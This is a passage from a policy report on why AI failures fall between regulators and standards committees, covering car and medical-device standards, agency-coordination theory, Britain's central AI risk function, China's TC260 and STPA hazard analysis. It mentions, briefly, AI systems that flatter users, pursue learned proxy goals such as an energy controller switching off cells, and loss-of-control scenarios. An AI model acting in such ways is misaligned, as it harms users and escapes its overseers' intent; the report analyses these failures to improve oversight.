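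The last column depends on the start date used for each case. For cars, the count starts in November 2011, when ISO 26262 excluded the performance of systems that work as designed. For medical devices, it starts with the 2012 government audit, although researchers had demonstrated attacks earlier. For learned goals, it starts with the 2021 CoinRun experiments in both the international and EU rows.

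A long wait for a rule doesn't show that a failure had no owner. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on workshops about earlier standards for banks, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. A new rule from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years, although OSHA is clearly responsible for hazards at work. By that measure, carmakers waited a fairly normal time. In the medical-device row, draft guidance took about a year and the statute about ten, so a quick first document is a poor guide to when a company will have to do anything.

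In the car and EU cases, the people responsible for the rules noticed the gap themselves. In four others, the warning came from researchers, auditors or the company whose product had gone wrong.

### How the failures slipped through

Boundaries can leave failures out whatever they are based on. Technical committees most often define their scopes by cause, and this is the usual explanation for the gaps. It fits cars well, because ISO 26262 began with malfunctions, and also the security groups in 3GPP and ISO/IEC, which look for an attacker. It doesn't fit medical devices, where ISO 14971 starts from harm, yet FDA's reviewers overlooked attackers for years. Nor does it fit chatbots, where FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends, or California's incident law, which depends on how bad the harm was.

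Specialists can fairly reply that narrow boundaries make them good at their work. The car case supports them, since the engineers who wrote the exclusion also noticed the gap it left and filled it. But that gap was close to their subject. Deliberate attack was further from the usual work of FDA's reviewers, and they missed it. Specialists seem better at fixing gaps than at seeing ones that require a different way of thinking, so they need an outsider to point those out.

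A second mechanism is to label a matter "implementation" in a note and leave it to suppliers. Almost all the evidence for this comes from mobile networks, where both RAN3 and the study that compared the groups did this. The EU's draft standards and ISO/PAS 8800 have a similar effect because they let the developer choose the measures and the evidence.

NIST's warning about premature standards supports leaving these choices open. Britain's technology department (DSIT) warned in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that acting before the risks are understood could leave the government unable to adapt. Narayanan and colleagues add that a standard tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long. Both points are objections to a fixed set of test questions, but much weaker objections to a general duty to test for proxies.

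Banking has a workable middle course. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, lets the most important banks choose the size of their buffer against bankruptcy within a set range. An AI committee could similarly specify what a test must reveal and let the developer design the test.

In a third mechanism, each body assumes that another has analysed the hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on other standards to identify hazards, but some of those standards don't apply to every system it covers. SC 42's proposal on generative AI refers readers elsewhere for security, privacy and functional safety. Three 3GPP groups have services for measuring a model's performance, but none has to check whether the measures are good. The supermarket chain and its software vendor could each believe that the other had tested the recruitment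 agent. Four cases support this mechanism, more than support the implementation notes, and it is harder to spot because each document looks complete by itself.

The last mechanism is coordination that settles terminology without changing who is responsible for what. 3GPP's comparison of its groups is the clearest example, and the overview that Europe's JTC 21 plans for its standards could become another, since it will contain no requirements. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, explain why this happens by treating overlap and coordination as separate dimensions of authority. They argue that confusing the two does harm. More meetings would help agencies that overlap without talking to each other, but not agencies that already talk constantly about a subject over which none of them has power.

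### Shared authority and the regulatory commons

Two theories about American agencies are relevant here, and they make different predictions. The law professor William Buzbee compared some neglected problems to an overused pasture and called the situation a "regulatory commons". Each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding an animal, but all the herders share the loss of grass. In a regulatory commons, several agencies could each deal with a problem, but none gains much by acting first.

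Buzbee gives several reasons why agencies that share a problem may fail to act on it. An agency is unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing about a bad situation it shares with others. If it does act, it can't control the other agencies, whose actions may make its rule ineffective. An official who wants credit therefore has little reason to take on the problem. Change is even harder when the harm is also spread thinly. This account contradicts the view, held in a large literature, that agencies will regulate too much.

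The theory fits the sycophancy case well until the spring of 2025. Several bodies could have acted on it, the harm to each user was usually small, and nobody lost a job for failing to act. The theory also fits 3GPP, where a plenary had the power to assign responsibility for model behaviour to a group, but no group had a reason to ask for it.

But in three of the seven cases, responsibility was not divided among several bodies. One ISO working group was responsible for the safety of car electronics, the FDA had device approval largely to itself, and SC 42 is the only ISO/IEC committee whose scope is AI. The FDA still overlooked attackers, and SC 42 has no visible test for a wrong goal, so a single owner can still neglect a risk.

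Buzbee's theory may apply mainly to the period before a scandal. The quick official response to the 2026 incidents looks like a counterexample, but Buzbee's own reasons can explain it. The White House issued its demand 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and California's governor revived parts of a bill he had vetoed. By then newspapers had named the companies and the victims, so an official could get credit for acting and blame for waiting. A system with a misdirected goal can operate for a long time without causing a scandal, as the cases of the valley callers and the rejected job applicants illustrate.

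*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) starts with agencies that already share a field and distinguishes four ways lawmakers create this arrangement. Each has a rough counterpart among the AI cases.

| How the authority is shared | Freeman and Rossi's example | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Several agencies have essentially the same function | The Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law | State attorneys general and the FTC on deceptive claims about chatbots |
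| Each agency has one part of a larger scheme | Fifteen federal agencies deal with food safety | FDA, state legislatures and courts on chatbots that people confide in |
| Agencies with different missions must cooperate on some tasks | Land managers and law-enforcement agencies on the US border | The two European committees that share the work on AI cybersecurity |
| Every agency must agree | Several regulators approve one power line across federal land | An ISO and an IEC committee, which must both approve a joint standard |

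Freeman and Rossi think "redundancy" is the wrong word for these arrangements, because waste is usually a smaller problem than inconsistency and gaps. Their best example is American financial regulation before 2010, when five federal agencies supervised different sectors. Critics complained both that the agencies duplicated each other's work and that certain financial companies outside banking escaped regulation altogether. A field can therefore have too many regulators and still have a failure that none of them is responsible for, as is now the case with chatbots.

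Shared authority also has benefits, including a backup when any single agency fails. The attorneys general could sue over ChatGPT even though FDA's intended-use test excluded it, and NHTSA could order a recall without waiting for a standards committee. Giving each failure exactly one owner would remove that backup.

Coordination, however, has an uneven record as a remedy in Freeman and Rossi's own examples. Agencies had 71 agreements with each other on food safety by one count from 2010, and federal auditors had found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources" in 2008. Some of the tools for coordination are also very weak. One pesticide law provides only that the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies, which it could probably do without the law. A liaison between ISO committees is not much stronger than that provision.

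The theory also assumes that somebody already has the authority to act. All four rows of the table describe power that lawmakers have already given out. If RAN3 excludes model performance and SA3 covers only attackers, better consultation between them will only confirm that neither covers the energy controller. Somebody above them has to change a mandate. An American president can press agencies to cooperate, and 3GPP has a plenary above its working groups, but no single body has authority over the FDA, a Florida court and ISO.

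### Remedies inside the existing system

The remedy with the best record was also the smallest change, a new document from the committee that already covered the neighbouring subject. Working group 8 produced the SOTIF standard this way, and AAMI went from security advice in TIR57 to requirements in SW96. The members already understood the older standard and could see where the new one had to connect to it. They could also start with a provisional document. This fits a lesson Narayanan and colleagues draw from cybersecurity, that committees should update standards in small steps as threats change.

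The weakness of writing a new standard is that it tends to keep the old method of identifying risks. The SOTIF standard, for instance, still has no step for listing goals, other than the intended one, that training would also have rewarded.

Joint working groups have produced less so far. SC 42 and SC 65A were still preparing their requirements for AI in safety functions in April 2024, and the European standard on AI cybersecurity was still in development in July 2026. Most of JTC 21's other standards were also unfinished then, so the joint arrangement may not be why the cybersecurity standard was incomplete. ISO and IEC committees can't form a joint group just to explore a new kind of failure.

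General duties that cover what the specific rules miss have produced the firmest action. They led to a recall and a lawsuit by nine states, which is more than any committee has achieved against a misdirected system, and neither required a new category of failure. Their drawback is that action tends to come after a system is released. At a February 2026 hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a member asked Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system before its release. Narayan named the conditions on automated decisions in a 2025 data law and said that many other areas rely on checking compliance afterwards (hearing transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

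A general duty works earlier when someone has to report under it. The EU's Code of Practice includes such a reporting requirement for the largest models and names the AI Office as the recipient. For everyone else, fear of liability discourages reports. OSHA partly addresses this by letting industry associations submit a common opinion to its public record without saying which company contributed what. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that professional bodies collect anonymous reports of AI risks in a similar way. Developers were the first to notice the failure in two of the seven cases, so these reports could give a standards committee the evidence it needs to justify a new project.

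A public authority can also influence a committee by taking part in its work. The European Commission requires its standards to cover the whole of the AI Act. *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge that included ten research interviews, found that Commission officials also took an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The EU itself acknowledged that this was exceptional.

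An official present at the meetings could point out that a draft has no test for a wrong goal, years before the Commission assesses the finished text. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standards. Companies accept these standards partly because technical experts reached a consensus on them. If the experts come to think that the Commission will decide the hard questions anyway, some may stop attending.

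### Britain's search for gaps between regulators

Britain tried the most direct remedy for failures without an owner, which is a team whose work includes looking for them. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports an earlier and stronger proposal, in which an advisory committee wanted to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, an independent statutory body that would identify gaps and advise regulators about them. Most contributors to the committee's review thought a single AI regulator was impractical because it would overlap with every regulator that already dealt with AI in its own sector.

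The government instead chose a central function inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It proposed this in a March 2023 white paper and gave details in February 2024. DSIT would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, partly to identify any that fall "across or in between the remits of regulators". It would also review gaps in the regulators' powers, and a steering committee would bring ministries and regulators together by spring 2024. The government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and gave it a role in helping organisations adopt AI responsibly.

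DSIT said it needed such a function because general-purpose AI does not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator". It gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, built by another company on a foreign model, which turns out to discriminate. British law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the party least able to find or fix the bias. The EU's rules on who counts as a provider are meant to solve the same problem.

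The ministry had set up its Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes ministers' written answers, describes the team's duties as of February 2024. The team assessed and monitored risks and identified "relevant risk owners across government", while the ministry took responsibility for reducing risks that cut across departments. On paper, this made the ministry a named default owner, which no other case in the table has for AI risks in general.

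The register's fate is less clear. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, ministers promised to begin publishing it in spring 2024. The government changed after a general election that July. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new ministers would introduce the register. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they replied that it already existed and that the government was considering how best to engage the public. This suggests that ministers had not yet published it.

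The register has had some value. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's statement that it includes loss-of-control scenarios, so at least one government has a team that has to think about them. But a register gives the team no power over companies. The team's authority over other departments also looks weak, since Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* "encourages" them to share their AI risk logs with the team.

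The promised review of regulators' powers has also gone slowly. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that a House of Commons committee welcomed the review in 2024 and warned that the election would delay any new law. At the human rights committee's February 2026 hearing, Chi Onwurah MP was still asking about the gap analysis that the Commons science committee had requested in 2023. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that by then at least 13 regulators had responsibilities touching AI and none was dedicated to it. Another witness had told Parliament, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had announced no plans to deal with significant gaps in regulators' capability and resources.

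Narayan did tell the hearing about one gap. The Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for illegal and harmful content, didn't cover some AI chatbots. It applied to services that connect users with each other or search the live internet, so a chatbot that does neither could fall outside it. The government had asked Parliament for powers to bring such chatbots in. Narayan credited conversations across Parliament and the testimony of parents whose children had died after other kinds of online harm. Narayan didn't mention the central function, which suggests that it wasn't the first to find the gap.

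The main objection to a central monitoring team is that it has blind spots of its own. A team in a ministry learns most of what it knows from departments and regulators. The regulators had assured the Commons committee that they were "well-placed to respond" to AI in their sectors. Thirteen such assurances could all be true without covering the risks that fall between sectors, and a team that collects them may conclude that all is well.

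Publishing the register would be an easy improvement. Outsiders could then say what was missing, as MedSec did for pacemakers and AI researchers did for learned goals. The ministry would have good reasons to withhold some scenarios, but it could publish a short title and the name of the responsible body for most of them. Banking regulation suggests that publication could also change incentives. Narayanan and colleagues recount how the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, publishes lists that push countries to act against illicit finance. If Buzbee is right that agencies neglect shared problems because nobody will blame them, a public list showing which risks have no owner would make it much easier to assign blame.

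### Merging the mandates: China and Homeland Security

A government could make one body responsible for both safety and security instead of monitoring the gap between them. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, points out that the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up is a permanent one. China looks like a natural test of lumping, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

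In practice, engineers still work in separate fields despite the shared word. Zhao lists separate families of Chinese national standards for functional safety, SOTIF and information security, which largely mirror the international ones. All of them have *anquan* in their titles, so engineers have lost an easy way to tell which field a document belongs to.

In Zhao's example, a developer claims that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard the developer has identified. An attacker could undermine that claim with a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers describe everything as an *anquan* (safety or security) problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence of how the car verifies its updates. Zhao therefore favours keeping safety and security analysis separate and having the specialists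 exchange findings at set points, an approach that Johnson and Kelly developed for complex systems.

In China, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has taken up AI risk as a whole. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024 and updated a year later, includes the risk that people lose control of AI. Some Western security specialists would like their own committees to do the same. But the framework consists of principles, a classification of risks and recommended measures, and it sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

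TC260 has written a test for other AI risks. Its February 2024 requirements for generative AI services tell providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. But the questions cover topics such as prohibited content and discrimination, so a model that had learned to please its users, or to pick option A, could pass. For loss of control, the finding in these texts is "assigned without a requirement or test", the same as for SC 42, even though TC260 approaches the subject from security and SC 42 from AI.

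The United States carried out a much larger merger after the attacks of September 2001, when Congress combined activities from more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi call it highly debatable whether this made the government more efficient or effective. Agencies continued to dispute who handled drug trafficking, and federal auditors thought the disputes could endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi argue more generally that a merger turns a problem between agencies into a problem within one. OpenAI's research and release teams had this kind of internal problem before the sycophantic update.

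### Hazard analysis that starts from losses

The remedies so far change who does the work. Another option is to change how those people or groups look for hazards. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works. Zhao lists STPA among the standard methods of safety engineering and mentions a security variant, STPA-Sec.

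An analyst follows four steps, and the energy-saving controller shows how they work.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. A resident dies because nobody can call an ambulance, and the dangerous condition is an inhabited area without coverage.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who gives commands to what and what information comes back. The controller switches cells on and off, the operator supervises the controller, and both rely on the dropped-call rate.
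3. Ask when each command would be unsafe. A command can cause harm if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong moment, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time. "Switch off this cell" is unsafe when no other cell covers the area.
4. Ask how the controller could come to give the unsafe command. Here the dropped-call rate counts only calls that have started, so nothing tells the controller or the operator about people who can't start one.

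In the fourth step, analysts find the flaw without asking whether a part broke or an attacker got in. They also find it before the controller has learned anything, because the missing feedback is visible in the diagram. For the gas company, they would ask at this step how the dispatch agent finds out about leaks it isn't sending crews to.

None of the bodies in the seven cases requires STPA, so it has no track record there. The closest evidence is the mixed record of ISO 14971, which also starts from harm but didn't keep FDA's reviewers from overlooking attackers. An analyst using STPA could similarly overlook a cause at the fourth step, because the method prompts the analyst to look for ways a controller could go wrong but doesn't supply the list of proxies.

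It also needs somebody who can see the whole system. A supplier of energy controllers doesn't know where the valleys are, and a 3GPP group sees only the messages between base stations. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that owners and operators of critical infrastructure track how their AI systems depend on each other, which would give them much of the diagram that the second step requires. A telecoms regulator could use the coverage obligations it already enforces to ask an operator for the completed analysis before any automated system is allowed to switch off the last cell in an area.
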